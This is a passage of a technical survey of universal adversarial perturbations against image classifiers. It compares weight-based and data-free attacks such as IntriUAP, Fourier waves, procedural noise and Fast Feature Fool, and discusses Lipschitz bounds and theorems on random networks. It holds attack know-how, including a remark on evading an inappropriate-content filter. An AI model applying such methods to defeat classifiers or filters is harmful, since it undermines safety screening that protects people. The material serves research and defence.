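For the first input, both hidden units stay positive, so the ReLU changes nothing. The lead falls by the full 0.8 and the network switches to class 2. For the second input, the first hidden unit rises from −0.2 to 0, but the ReLU outputs zero in both cases, so that unit doesn't contribute its 0.2 share of the effect and the lead falls by only 0.6.

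In this network, the perturbation loses strength but still points in the right direction, because no pixel has opposite effects through the two hidden units. In a larger network, raising a pixel may lower the lead through one unit and increase it through another. U adds both effects as if both units were active, so the larger effect determines the sign. If the unit with the larger effect outputs zero on an image, the perturbation moves the pixel in the wrong direction.

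The formula also contains the class j, so the perturbation is class-wise, and the attacker has to know an image's class before choosing what to add. Averaging the expression inside the sign function over the classes doesn't remove this requirement, because the expression is proportional to ū − uⱼ, where ū is the average of all the rows, and these vectors sum to zero over the K classes.

The opposite perturbation, −Δⱼ, raises the score of class j relative to the average of the others, and an attacker could add it to any image to try to make j a dominant class. But the published fooling rates are for the class-wise version. Gupta and colleagues point out that some attackers can use the class-wise version without knowing an image's class. For example, someone who wants to stop a filter from labelling images as inappropriate can add the perturbation against that label to every image.

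### The cost of ignoring nonlinearity

With the usual limit of 10 per pixel, the closed form fooled VGG-F on 51.7% of ImageNet validation images, CaffeNet on 47.3%, VGG-16 on 46.0%, ResNet-18 on 43.6% and ResNet-50 on 33.8%. Random perturbations reached 8% to 10%, so the product of the weight matrices contains useful information about how to fool the network. But the 2016 algorithm, which used images, did far better on VGG-F, CaffeNet and VGG-16, and it didn't need to know each image's class.

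To see where the loss came from, Gupta and colleagues started with a stronger attack and introduced their approximations one at a time. This attack makes a new perturbation for each image. It replaces the network with its linear approximation at that image and pushes the image towards the nearest class.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear approximation at each image, nearest class | 97.47% | 97.45% | 99.43% |
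| The same, but towards the average of the other classes | 81.45% | 83.89% | 96.23% |
| Activation functions removed as well | 87.49% | 51.75% | 46.00% |

On VGG-16, the attack lost three percentage points without knowledge of the nearest class, and another fifty when the activation functions were removed. The weights are identical in all three rows. The last step removes information about which units each image switches on, which can't be determined from the weights alone.

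The last step also replaces a separate perturbation for each image with one for each class, so the comparison is not completely clean. That change alone should lower the fooling rate only slightly, because Lee and colleagues fooled VGG-16 on 96.26% of images with a single perturbation for all classes, which they computed by running the network on noise. Most of the fifty-point difference is therefore probably because the linear network approximates VGG-16 poorly.

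On MNIST, removing the activation functions raised the fooling rate. The MNIST network has four layers of weights, the CIFAR-10 network six and VGG-16 sixteen, so the approximation may get worse with depth. But the maximum perturbation size also differed, from 30% of the pixel range on MNIST to about 4% on ImageNet.

Gupta and colleagues also tested how flat the decision boundaries of the MNIST network are. They found points on the boundary between two digits by moving from an image of one digit towards an adversarial example classified as the other, and fitted a flat surface to these points. The fit was good (a predicted R² of at least 0.9) for 38 of 81 pairs of digits. They describe the boundaries as largely linear, which overstates the result because just under half of the pairs had a good fit. The description is also hard to extend to networks trained on ImageNet, because Moosavi-Dezfooli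 and colleagues plotted curved boundaries for CaffeNet.

Some ImageNet classes resisted the attack much better than others, and they were mostly the same classes on VGG-16 and ResNet-18. The fooling rate for a class differed between the two networks by only 11 percentage points on average. The networks have different weights and designs, but they were trained on the same photographs. A class's vulnerability to the perturbation therefore seems to depend more on what its pictures look like than on the details of one network's weights.

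### A layer that needs no approximation

Another way to deal with the nonlinearity is to choose one that is easier to analyse. In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) study layers that multiply the input by two matrices, W and V, and then multiply the two results entry by entry. Such a layer has no ReLU, so an image cannot switch off any of its units. Each output is a product of two weighted sums, such as (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂), which equals x₁² − x₂².

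The score for any class can be rewritten in the same way as a sum of squares:

score = Σ λᵢ (vᵢ·x)²

The vectors vᵢ and numbers λᵢ are the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of a matrix that can be computed from the weights without any data. Each vᵢ is a pattern in the input, and λᵢ determines how strongly that pattern counts for or against the class.

Pearce and colleagues applied this to a small MNIST classifier with one bilinear layer. They took the ten strongest positive patterns and, without running the network or using any images, computed a mask for each that activates its own pattern and none of the other nine. Adding a mask for the digit 3 to images lowered the network's accuracy much more than adding a randomly shuffled copy of the mask did, and many of the misclassified images were classified as 3s.

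Even with an exact formula, the effect depends on the image. Adding a mask m changes a term from λ(v·x)² to λ(v·x + v·m)², a difference of λ(v·m)(2v·x + v·m). This difference can be negative if the image already contains the pattern with the opposite sign.

The same study gives some evidence about where the patterns come from. Networks that started from different random weights had very similar top patterns, with a cosine similarity between 0.8 and 0.9, but changing the training changed the patterns. When Pearce and colleagues trained without adding noise to the images, the network overfitted to a few pixels near the edge that are active in less than 1% of the samples. They could see this in the weights and built a mask by hand that used only the edge pixels. An attacker could find this weakness by inspecting the weights, but the network learned it from chance features of the training set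 and would have been less likely to do so with noisier training images.

The method is hard to extend to the classifiers in most UAP research. Networks such as VGG-16 use ReLUs, and even for deeper bilinear networks, Pearce and colleagues had to run the model on data to find meaningful output directions.

### Following the perturbation through the layers

Yan and Tian (2025), in *Data-Free Universal Attack by Exploiting the Intrinsic Vulnerability of Deep Models*, keep the layers separate instead of multiplying them together. Their method, IntriUAP, relies on the Lipschitz constant of a function, which is the largest factor by which the function can increase the distance between two inputs. A ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and so does max-pooling, so neither can make a perturbation longer. A weight matrix can, by a factor of up to its top singular value, written ‖W‖. For a network made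 only of such parts, the Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the top singular values:

Lip(f) ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ ··· ‖Wₙ‖

Yan and Tian conclude that the linear layers dominate a network's vulnerability. An ideal perturbation would reach every layer pointing along that layer's top singular vector vₖ. If ξ is the perturbation and δₖ is the change it causes in the input to layer k, the attack looks for the ξ that maximises

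Σₖ |δₖ(ξ)·vₖ|

with no entry of ξ larger than 10. It proceeds as follows:

1. Write each convolutional, batch normalisation and fully connected layer as a matrix, and compute its top singular vector.
2. Choose an artificial starting input and a starting perturbation.
3. Compute δₖ for each layer in turn, as the difference between the signals with and without the perturbation.
4. Use the gradient of the sum to adjust ξ so that the sum increases.
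5. Bring ξ back within the budget, and repeat from step 3 until the sum settles.

The procedure uses no photographs or labels. Unlike the closed form, it also doesn't need the predicted class, so it produces one perturbation for all images. In networks with batch normalisation, however, the matrices contain a little information about the training data, because they include the standard deviations that those layers stored during training.

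The fooling rates below compare IntriUAP with two other data-free methods and with SGA, a 2023 method that uses ImageNet training images. Zhang, Benz and colleagues published the older of those two data-free methods in 2021.

| Network | Yan and Tian | Zhang, Benz and colleagues | Lee and colleagues | SGA, with training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 94.03% | 91.07% | 91.77% | 97.43% |
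| VGG-16 | 93.40% | 89.48% | 96.26% | 98.36% |
| VGG-19 | 92.28% | 86.81% | 94.65% | 97.69% |
| ResNet-152 | 65.47% | 65.35% | 85.65% | 94.04% |
| GoogLeNet | 60.42% | 87.57% | 81.43% | 92.12% |

On AlexNet and the two VGG networks, IntriUAP came within six percentage points of SGA. When SGA had only 500 images, it did worse than IntriUAP on every network except GoogLeNet. Its rate on VGG-16, for example, was 89.83%. On at least some networks, an attacker with the model file and no photographs may therefore do better than one who also has a few hundred photographs.

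IntriUAP's results on ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet are much weaker, about 30 points behind SGA with the full data. In Yan and Tian's comparison, four older data-free methods beat IntriUAP on GoogLeNet, including *Ask, Acquire, and Attack*, which reached 75.28% with its synthetic images. IntriUAP therefore does worse on GoogLeNet because it finds less of what the trained model contains, not because GoogLeNet is especially resistant to attacks without data.

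Comparisons between data-free methods are also less reliable than two-decimal figures make them look, because papers can report very different fooling rates for the same method. For GD-UAP, a 2018 method that maximises a network's activations, Yan and Tian list a fooling rate of 63.08% on VGG-16, while Lee and colleagues list 90.01%. IntriUAP's advantage over GD-UAP on VGG-16 is therefore about 30 percentage points using Yan and Tian's figure, but about 3 using Lee and colleagues'.

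### A bound that networks don't reach

Yan and Tian's theorem gives an upper limit on how much a network can amplify a perturbation, but it doesn't show that any perturbation comes near that limit. In the worked example, W₁ and W₂ both have a top singular value of about 2.30, so the limit is 2.30 × 2.30 ≈ 5.30. But the top singular value of their product is only 4.16, and adding a ReLU can't raise it.

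The reason is that W₁ most strongly amplifies a change that ends up almost entirely in the second hidden unit, whereas W₂ most strongly amplifies a change in the first. A perturbation perfectly aligned with W₁'s top singular vector therefore reaches W₂ at an angle of about 56° to W₂'s top singular vector. One perturbation can't be ideal for both layers, and a deep network has many more layers.

Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, studied this gap seven years before IntriUAP. They showed that a fully connected network reaches the product bound only if each activation layer turns the top output direction of one matrix into the top input direction of the next. A ReLU can do little to turn a direction, since it only keeps each entry or sets it to zero. If the directions of successive layers were random and each matrix had one dominant direction, every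 activation layer would reduce the amplification by a factor of about π. With five weight matrices and four activation layers, the true value would then be about a hundred times smaller than the bound.

Scaman and Virmaux also measured the gap in trained networks with two inputs, where a fine grid can cover the whole input space. For a network with four layers, the product bound was 33 and the grid search found a value of 6.6. For one with ten layers, the bound was 19,248 and the search found about 17, so the bound grew almost 600-fold while the measured value less than tripled. For AlexNet, the bound was 36 million. The exact constant is unknown because computing it is intractable in general, even for networks with two layers, but they thought the bound was probably far too high. A refined bound that accounts for the misalignment was about 5.5 million.

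The factor of π is only an illustration, since *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) points out that the singular vectors of real networks are not independent from layer to layer. Training may align them better than chance. Even so, *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) says that the product bound, which it describes as the most popular one for large networks, can be "overly conservative". The bound holds for every activation function with a Lipschitz constant of 1, so it doesn't use the fact that a ReLU's slope is always between 0 and 1.

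Even a tight bound would not say much about UAPs. A Lipschitz constant describes the most sensitive point anywhere in the input space, which may look nothing like a photograph, while a UAP has to work on most photographs. A large change in the output is also not necessarily a change of class. Consider another classifier for two-pixel images:

cat = 3x₁ + x₂
dog = x₁ + 3x₂

The matrix's top singular vector is along (1, 1), with a stretch factor of 4. Adding (1, 1) to an image raises both scores by 4 and never changes the answer. The direction that changes the answer is (1, −1), which the matrix stretches by a factor of only 2. The formula of Gupta and colleagues finds this direction because it compares the rows of the matrix with each other. IntriUAP doesn't use the difference between classes, so its success on VGG-16 means that the most amplified directions in that network usually do affect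 the choice of class. The theorem doesn't predict this property of the trained network.

### Networks with branches

The theorem fits a plain chain of layers such as VGG-16, but ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet are not built that way. A ResNet consists of residual blocks. In each block, the input goes through a few weight layers and also around them through a skip connection, and the block adds the two results. Yan and Tian acknowledge that this makes the network more complex but say it still fits their framework.

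The theorem's product bound is wrong as stated for a block with a skip connection. If all the block's weights are zero, the product is zero, but the block still passes on its input, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Scaman and Virmaux's general algorithm handles this case correctly by adding the contributions of all the routes. If the weighted route has a bound of s, the whole block has a bound of 1 + s. For ten blocks with s = 0.5, this gives 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58, whereas multiplying only the weighted routes gives 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001.

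Part of the perturbation can therefore travel deep into a ResNet without any weight matrix in the blocks acting on it. The top singular vectors describe only the part that those matrices do act on. GoogLeNet's modules send the same input through several parallel branches and join the outputs. Each branch has its own top singular vector, and a perturbation generally can't line up with all of them.

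These are also the two networks on which IntriUAP does worst, which suggests that the branches may be the cause. But ResNet-152 is also far deeper than the VGG networks, and no experiment has separated the two effects. One could separate them by training two networks of the same depth on the same data, one with skip connections and one without, and running IntriUAP on both.

### The starting input

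Yan and Tian compute the change at each layer as δₖ₊₁ = Wₖ(xₖ + δₖ) − Wₖxₖ, where xₖ is the signal that the starting input produces at layer k. The xₖ terms cancel, leaving Wₖδₖ. If the program followed the formula literally, the objective would not depend on the starting input.

The solution would then closely resemble the closed form of Gupta and colleagues, since both would be the sign of a vector built from products of weight matrices. To compute it, one would take the top singular vector of each layer, trace it back to the pixels by multiplying it by the transposed matrices of the earlier layers, add the results with the right plus and minus signs, and take the sign of each entry.

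But the reported fooling rates do depend on the starting input, in most cases heavily:

| Starting input | AlexNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range prior | 91.60% | 93.40% | 92.14% | 65.47% | 60.42% |
| Gaussian noise | 92.61% | 86.03% | 82.00% | 50.50% | 47.80% |
| Uniform noise | 92.58% | 80.40% | 81.56% | 48.00% | 45.56% |

Replacing the range prior with uniform noise lowered the rate by 13 points on VGG-16 and by more than 17 on ResNet-152. It made almost no difference on AlexNet.

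The most likely explanation is that the program passes both signals through the ReLUs, so the starting input determines which units are active and which changes pass through. Gupta and colleagues lost this information when they removed the activation functions. Another possibility is that the search reaches different solutions depending on where it starts, because the absolute values in the objective allow many combinations of signs. Both may contribute.

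If the first explanation is correct, IntriUAP is not strictly a weights-only attack, because it runs the network on an input and relies on the response. Producing a suitable input takes little knowledge of the data. The average colour in the range prior is only three numbers, which anyone who runs the model normally needs anyway. The two kinds of noise also carry a little information about the data, because both are close to the brightness of an average ImageNet picture. The Gaussian noise has a mean of 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the uniform noise lies between 0.40 and 0.60. How IntriUAP would perform with inputs far from this average, such as nearly black ones, is an open question.

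Yan and Tian conclude more broadly, from earlier successes with fixed patterns and random noise, that UAPs exist mainly because of "intrinsic flaws within the models themselves", rather than because they were learned from many samples. This is largely right about what an attacker needs, but it doesn't explain why the network is sensitive. The theorem holds for any weights, whether random or trained on any kind of data, and the experiments used only ready-made networks trained on ImageNet.

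### After IntriUAP

Nobody appears to have published a stronger method in 2025 or 2026 that computes UAPs for ImageNet networks from the weight matrices alone. Recent data-free work has focused more on the artificial inputs. For example, the method of Lee and colleagues runs the network on noise combined with pieces of the perturbation. Its largest advantage over IntriUAP, about 20 points, is on the two networks with branches. In 2026, *LymphNode* adopted GD-UAP, an eight-year-old data-free method that also runs the network on artificial inputs.

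Weight-based attacks are supposed to exploit one particular set of weights, yet perturbations computed from another network's weights sometimes work about as well. In the experiments of Gupta and colleagues, perturbations computed from VGG-16 fooled VGG-16 on 46.0% of images, while those computed from ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 fooled it on 46.9% and 48.1%. With IntriUAP, a perturbation computed from AlexNet fooled GoogLeNet on 56.8% of images, compared with 60.2% for one computed from GoogLeNet's own weights.

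Perturbations don't transfer this well between every pair of networks. The IntriUAP perturbation computed from VGG-16 fooled ResNet-152 on only 35.7% of images, while the one computed from ResNet-152's own weights fooled it on 65.5%. The closed-form perturbation computed from VGG-F, an older and shallower network, fooled VGG-16 on 25.2%. But where the transfer is nearly complete, the attack must exploit something both networks share. As with the 2016 perturbations, that could come from convolution or from ImageNet.

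## What convolution contributes

The ImageNet networks described so far all consist largely of convolutional layers, which reuse the same small filters across the image. Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, showed that, whatever values the filters have, the input directions such a layer stretches most are waves, which look like evenly spaced stripes.

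### Waves on a ring of four pixels

Suppose an image has four pixels in a row, x₀ to x₃, and a layer adds each pixel to its right-hand neighbour, so yᵢ = xᵢ + xᵢ₊₁. The edges wrap around, so x₀ is the right-hand neighbour of x₃. Three frequencies fit on this ring: the constant pattern (1, 1, 1, 1), the slow wave (1, 0, −1, 0) and the alternating pattern (1, −1, 1, −1).

The layer turns the constant pattern into (2, 2, 2, 2), which is twice as long, and the alternating pattern into zeros. It turns the slow wave into (1, −1, −1, 1). This is still a slow wave, shifted by half a pixel and √2 times as long. Other filters stretch the same three waves by different factors:

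| Layer | Constant | Slow wave | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| yᵢ = xᵢ + xᵢ₊₁ | 2 | 1.41 | 0 |
| yᵢ = xᵢ − xᵢ₊₁ | 0 | 1.41 | 2 |
| yᵢ = xᵢ − xᵢ₊₂ | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The waves are the same in every row because a convolution only adds up shifted copies of its input, each multiplied by one filter value. Shifting a wave doesn't change its frequency, and adding waves of one frequency gives another wave of that frequency. Waves of different frequencies are also perpendicular, so the layer can't stretch a mixture of them more than it stretches the best one alone. For a ring of N pixels and a filter with values c₀, c₁ and so on, the stretch factor of the wave that repeats k times around the ring is

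|Σⱼ cⱼ exp(2πi·jk/N)|

where i is the square root of −1. The filter determines this factor but has no influence on the waves themselves. The architecture therefore fixes the family of directions, while the learned weights decide which frequency does the most damage.

The direction that a convolution stretches most is a single pure wave, which an attacker can describe with very few numbers. This is more useful than knowing only that a perturbation is made of waves, which rules out very little because any picture is a sum of waves.

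### From one layer to a network

In a photograph, a wave has one frequency across the image and another down it. Each layer also has several channels, such as the three colours of the input. The top singular vector is then a wave with a single pair of frequencies but a different strength in each channel.

Tsuzuku and Sato proved that a stack of convolutional layers without activation functions also preserves a wave's frequency, because no layer changes it. A skip connection preserves it too, since it adds an input and an output that have the same frequency. Batch normalisation in a finished network only rescales and shifts each channel, so it doesn't change the frequency either.

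Strided layers, which compute an output only at every second or third position, complicate the result. Suppose a layer on the ring outputs only x₀ and x₂. The constant and alternating patterns both become (1, 1), and the layer stretches their sum, (2, 0, 2, 0), more than either one alone. In two dimensions, a singular vector of a layer with stride 2 can combine up to four waves. Many ImageNet networks halve the image's width and height five times, from 224 pixels to 7, so up to 1,024 waves could combine over the whole network. A few waves therefore describe single layers better than whole networks.

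The proof does not cover nonlinear activations. A ReLU turns the slow wave (1, 0, −1, 0) into (1, 0, 0, 0), a single bright pixel that contains all three frequencies. The proof also does not cover max-pooling or zero padding, which most networks use instead of wrap-around edges.

The results also describe disturbances inside the network, which may not change the predicted class. ResNet and GoogLeNet average each channel over all positions before computing their logits, and every wave except the constant one averages to zero. In a linear version of these networks without strides, therefore, only a uniform change of colour could alter the prediction. If stripes fool the real networks, the activations, strides, pooling and edges must be the cause. Tsuzuku and Sato acknowledge that the linear approximation may be poor for deep networks, and they treat sensitivity to waves as a hypothesis to test.

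### An attack with a single wave

The single Fourier attack adds the same wave to all three colour channels of every image. To choose the frequency, the attacker adds each candidate wave to a batch of images and keeps the one that changes the predicted class of the most images. The attacker must be able to query the model and see its predicted labels, but doesn't need its weights, logits or training data.

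On ImageNet, Tsuzuku and Sato used a single wave for four networks. They also tried replacing the wave with its sign, which turns smooth stripes into hard-edged ones.

| Perturbation | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise, budget 10 | 8.2% | 8.5% | 11.5% | 9.5% |
| One wave, budget 10 | 34.6% | 38.7% | 49.7% | 36.8% |
| Hard-edged wave, budget 10 | 44.1% | 40.1% | 53.3% | 39.5% |
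| Best UAP from 2016, budget 10 | 45.5% | 49.7% | 64.8% | 56.0% |
| One wave, budget 20 | 62.3% | 68.5% | 76.3% | 63.5% |

The smooth wave changed about 40% of predictions at the usual budget and nearly 70% at twice that budget. Tsuzuku and Sato call these results comparable to those of the 2016 UAPs, but the comparison favours the wave because they tested the UAPs on networks they had trained themselves, while Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had computed the UAPs from other copies. The UAPs changed 78.9% of predictions on the original GoogLeNet but only 45.5% on the new copy. A single wave is therefore about as effective as some transferred UAPs, and much weaker than a UAP computed for the network under attack.

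### Is convolution the cause?

To check whether waves are special, Tsuzuku and Sato also changed one pixel at a time by the full range of 255. This fooled almost no network. The comparison is reasonably fair on the small CIFAR images, where a wave of height 10 has about the same overall length as the single-pixel change. On ImageNet, they used waves of height 20, which are about twelve times as long as the single-pixel change, so the comparison is less fair.

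They then repeated the wave test on fully connected networks with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. These networks have no shared filters, so the theory does not predict that they will be sensitive to waves. In most cases, they lacked the sensitive frequencies that the convolutional networks had. This is the most direct evidence in the study that convolution matters, but it covers only waves, one fully connected design and no ImageNet network. A fully connected network can still have universal perturbations of other shapes, as the cat and dog classifier does.

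Convolution isn't sufficient either, because the same architecture can be very sensitive to waves or almost immune to them, depending on its training data. With a budget of 30, the best wave changed 64.9% of LeNet's predictions when the network was trained on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, but only 0.4% when it was trained on MNIST. For DenseNet, the figures were 50.5% and 0.2%. Tsuzuku and Sato suspect that MNIST's uniform images make it easier for a network to pick out the true signal.

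The size of the filters may also explain why the sensitive frequencies tend to form patches, in which neighbouring frequencies have similar fooling rates. When a filter has only a few values, the sum in the stretch factor changes slowly with k, so the filter can't respond strongly to one frequency but not to the next. Tsuzuku and Sato confirmed this by training 3×3 filters to respond as strongly as possible to one chosen wave and finding that they also responded to similar waves.

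Ordinary UAPs seem to use the same weakness. Tsuzuku and Sato split the published 2016 UAPs for six networks into their component waves. The UAPs contained more low and middle frequencies than random noise did, and ImageNet networks were also more sensitive to those frequencies than to high ones. The evidence is a set of heat maps, with no measure of how closely they match. Some CIFAR networks were sensitive to hundreds of different waves, all perpendicular to each other, which fits the earlier finding that one network has many nearly perpendicular UAPs.

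### Noise, stripes and checkerboards

Other simple patterns also work. *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González, 2018) uses two kinds of noise from computer graphics, where artists draw natural-looking textures with them. To make Perlin noise, a program assigns random slopes to the points of a grid and interpolates smoothly between them. The researchers then applied a sine function to the result, which produces winding bands. Gabor noise consists of many copies of a small striped patch at random positions. Four numbers control the appearance of each kind.

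They drew 1,000 patterns of each kind with a budget of 16 and tested them on 5,000 ImageNet images. They measured success as the share of images that the network misclassifies, including those it gets wrong without a perturbation. For Inception v3, this share was 22.3% on clean images and 27.0% with typical random noise, compared with 49.1% for the median Gabor pattern and 57.7% for the median Perlin pattern. One Perlin pattern reached 73.2% on Inception v3, 77.4% on ResNet-50 and 86.7% on VGG-19.

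Unlike the strongest UAPs, most of these patterns don't push images into a single class. For about 80% of the Perlin patterns, no class received more than 10% of the images. The classes that did receive many images, such as "maze", "shower curtain" and "brain coral", had similar textures. "Brain coral" was also the dominant class of a UAP for VGG-16.

Zhang and colleagues, in their 2021 study of data-free attacks, used even simpler patterns. With a budget of a tenth of the pixel range, about 25 on the usual scale, they measured the average accuracy of eight ImageNet networks:

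| Pattern | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 67.3% |
| Horizontal lines | 35.9% |
| Vertical lines | 32.3% |
| Checkerboard | 25.3% |

The checkerboard lowered VGG-19's accuracy to 3.1%, but SENet still classified 50.5% of the images correctly. The checkerboard outperformed an attack that trains a substitute model and computes a separate perturbation for each image. That attack left an average accuracy of 31.2%. The perturbation budget was two and a half times the usual one, so these figures aren't comparable with the fooling rates of most UAPs.

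An attacker who uses such a pattern needs neither the weights nor any images, so a data-free attack can succeed without extracting anything from a particular set of weights. This doesn't show that the architecture is the cause. Co and colleagues point out that filters trained on photographs often come to resemble the striped patches in Gabor noise, so the patterns may work because they match what the networks have learned.

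### Networks with random weights

All these tests used trained networks. An untrained network has an architecture but has learned nothing from data, so its weaknesses can't come from training images. Since 2020, several groups have proved that networks with random weights have adversarial examples.

The argument is simplest for a linear function f(x) = w·x of d inputs, whose sign decides between two classes. A random w is nearly perpendicular to any given x, so |w·x| is typically about ‖w‖‖x‖/√d. Moving x a distance of about ‖x‖/√d along w is therefore enough to change the sign. For an ImageNet photograph, this distance is about 0.26% of ‖x‖.

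*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) extended this result, up to logarithmic factors, to fully connected ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) covered two-layer networks with many more hidden units than inputs. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) then proved a theorem for deeper networks.

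Their theorem concerns a fully connected network f with d inputs, k hidden ReLU layers and one output. Each weight is an independent normal random number with mean 0 and variance 1/m, where m is the number of inputs to its layer. Let n be the smallest and N the largest of d and the k layer widths. For each k, there are constants c₁, c₂ and c₃ such that the following holds for every δ between 0 and 1, provided that n ≥ c₁(log N)^(c₂) · log(1/δ). For any fixed input x ≠ 0, with probability at least 1 − δ, there is a number η for which

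- f(x + η∇f(x)) has the opposite sign to f(x) and is at least as large in absolute value;
- ‖η∇f(x)‖ ≤ c₃ ‖x‖ √(log(1/δ)/d).

The gradient ∇f(x) is the direction in which f rises fastest at x. The theorem holds because random networks of this kind are almost linear near x. The constants grow with the depth k. Bartlett and colleagues also show that some random networks with very many layers are almost constant, so they have no adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removes the restriction on width and allows a much wider range of activation functions.

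These theorems apply to one input at a time, because the perturbation follows the gradient at x and another input generally has a different gradient. The theorems do show that a network can be vulnerable without having learned any non-robust features, since they hold for untrained networks with random weights.

Bubeck and colleagues study the network f(x) = (1/√k) Σ aᵢ ReLU(wᵢ·x), where k is now the number of hidden units, the vectors wᵢ are random and each aᵢ is randomly 1 or −1. They add, without writing out the proof, that a universal perturbation along Σ aᵢwᵢ, which doesn't depend on x, can replace the gradient step. This works because ReLU(t) = t/2 + |t|/2, so half of the network is a linear function with the same gradient everywhere, and the effects of the |t| terms roughly cancel along this direction.

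This suggests that some universal sensitivity exists before any training. But the step must go in opposite directions for inputs with positive and negative outputs, so a single fixed vector can reliably fool only one of the two classes. The network is also fully connected, so the result doesn't depend on convolution.

### Random convolutional networks

*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) later proved that random convolutional networks also have adversarial examples, but the proof doesn't provide a way to find them. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) showed that one gradient step finds an adversarial example with probability at least 0.95. The theorem covers smooth activation functions, which excludes the ReLU, but Daniely and Mehalel expect it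 to extend to the ReLU as well.

Both results again concern a single fixed input. Daniely's theorem for ReLU networks and the 2026 theorem also require the number of input channels to grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of positions. A colour photograph has three channels regardless of its size, so neither theorem strictly applies to large photographs.

Daniely and Mehalel's 2026 proof uses the same split into waves as Tsuzuku and Sato, and one of its intermediate results bears on the earlier finding. In a random convolutional layer with enough channels, all the singular values lie between two fixed positive constants with probability at least 0.99. When they do, the layer doesn't stretch any frequency enormously more than another. The ring example illustrates why, because if the filter values are independent random numbers with mean zero and equal variance, the square of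 the stretch factor has the same average at every frequency.

Training therefore probably accounts for much of trained networks' strong preference for certain frequencies. The architecture could also contribute, since average-pooling, for example, weakens high frequencies even in an untrained network.

Measurements on untrained networks could settle how much convolution contributes to universal perturbations, but the available ones cover perturbations found separately for each input. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports attacks on fully connected and convolutional networks with random weights, including LeNet. For each input size, the experiment attacked 200 random networks at 10 random points each and recorded the distance from each point to its nearest adversarial example. Nobody seems to have measured how often one fixed perturbation changes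 an untrained network's predictions on real photographs.

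## Exciting the network without images

Most data-free attacks run the trained network instead of analysing its weight matrices, and adjust the perturbation to make the network's units respond as strongly as possible. These attacks differ in which response they increase and which artificial image, if any, they add the perturbation to. Between 2017 and 2025, changes to both raised the best published fooling rate on VGG-16 from 47% to 96%.

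### One step of Fast Feature Fool

The first attack of this kind came from Mopuri and Garg (2017), in *Fast Feature Fool*. An attacker without images can't check whether a perturbation changes an image's predicted class, so they chose an indirect goal. If the perturbation makes every layer respond strongly, they reasoned, these spurious responses should mislead each following layer until the network can no longer tell what the photograph shows. The attack minimises the loss

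Loss = −log( l̄₁(δ) · l̄₂(δ) ··· l̄_K(δ) )

with no entry of the perturbation δ larger than 10. Here l̄ᵢ(δ) is the average activation of layer i, after its ReLU, when the network receives only δ as input. The product usually covers all K convolutional layers.

The three-pixel network from the closed-form attack is enough to show one step. Its first layer computes h₁ = x₁ − x₃ and h₂ = 2x₂ + x₃, and its second computes h₁ + h₂ and 2h₁ − h₂. Each layer now ends in a ReLU.

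1. Suppose the current perturbation is (4, 2, −1). The first layer's activations are 5 and 3, with an average of 4. The second layer's are 8 and 7, with an average of 7.5. The loss is −log(4 × 7.5) ≈ −3.40.
2. Compute how each average changes with the three pixels. The first has the gradient (0.5, 1, 0) and the second (1.5, 0, −1.5). Divide each gradient by its layer's current average and add the results, which gives (0.325, 0.25, −0.2).
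3. Move the perturbation in this direction. With a step size of 20, it becomes (10.5, 7, −5).
4. Cut it back to the budget, which gives (10, 7, −5).

The averages are now 12 and 22.5, and the loss has fallen to about −5.60. The division in step 2 comes from the logarithm and gives more weight to layers that respond weakly. If the loss used the sum of the averages instead, a layer with large activations could dominate it. Mopuri and Garg found that using the product of the averages gave stronger perturbations.

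The real attack starts from random noise and uses an optimiser that adapts the step size for each pixel. Many pixels soon reach the limit of 10, and clipping cancels any further increase. The program therefore shrinks the perturbation to between −5 and 5 every 300 steps, which keeps the pattern and makes room for new changes. The computation took 54 seconds for CaffeNet, compared with more than an hour for the 2016 algorithm.

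The method's weakness is that large activations don't necessarily favour a different class. If the second layer in the example produced the logits, without a ReLU, the perturbation (10, 7, −5) alone would give logits of 24 and 21, shifting the difference between the classes by only 3. The closed-form perturbation for the same weights and budget, (10, −10, −10), would shift it by 80 if no unit switched off.

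Even so, Mopuri and Garg fooled VGG-F on 81.59% of ImageNet validation images and CaffeNet on 80.92%. The rates were lower on the deeper networks, at 56.44% on GoogLeNet, 47.10% on VGG-16 and 43.62% on VGG-19.

### Noise in place of the photograph

One reason for the lower rates may be the scale of the input. During the optimisation the network receives only values between −10 and 10, but the attack adds the perturbation to a photograph with values from 0 to 255. A perturbation that excites a layer by itself may have little effect when combined with this much stronger signal. The photograph also determines which ReLUs are active, and these may differ from the ones that the perturbation activated by itself.

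In *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu (2018) therefore gave the attack a range prior and called the result GD-UAP. They drew Gaussian noise with the average colour of the training images and a spread that put 99.9% of the values between 0 and 255. The attack maximised the network's activations when the perturbation was added to this noise. They also replaced each layer's average activation with the length of its activation vector, and shrank the perturbation only when the share of its pixels at the size limit had stopped growing.

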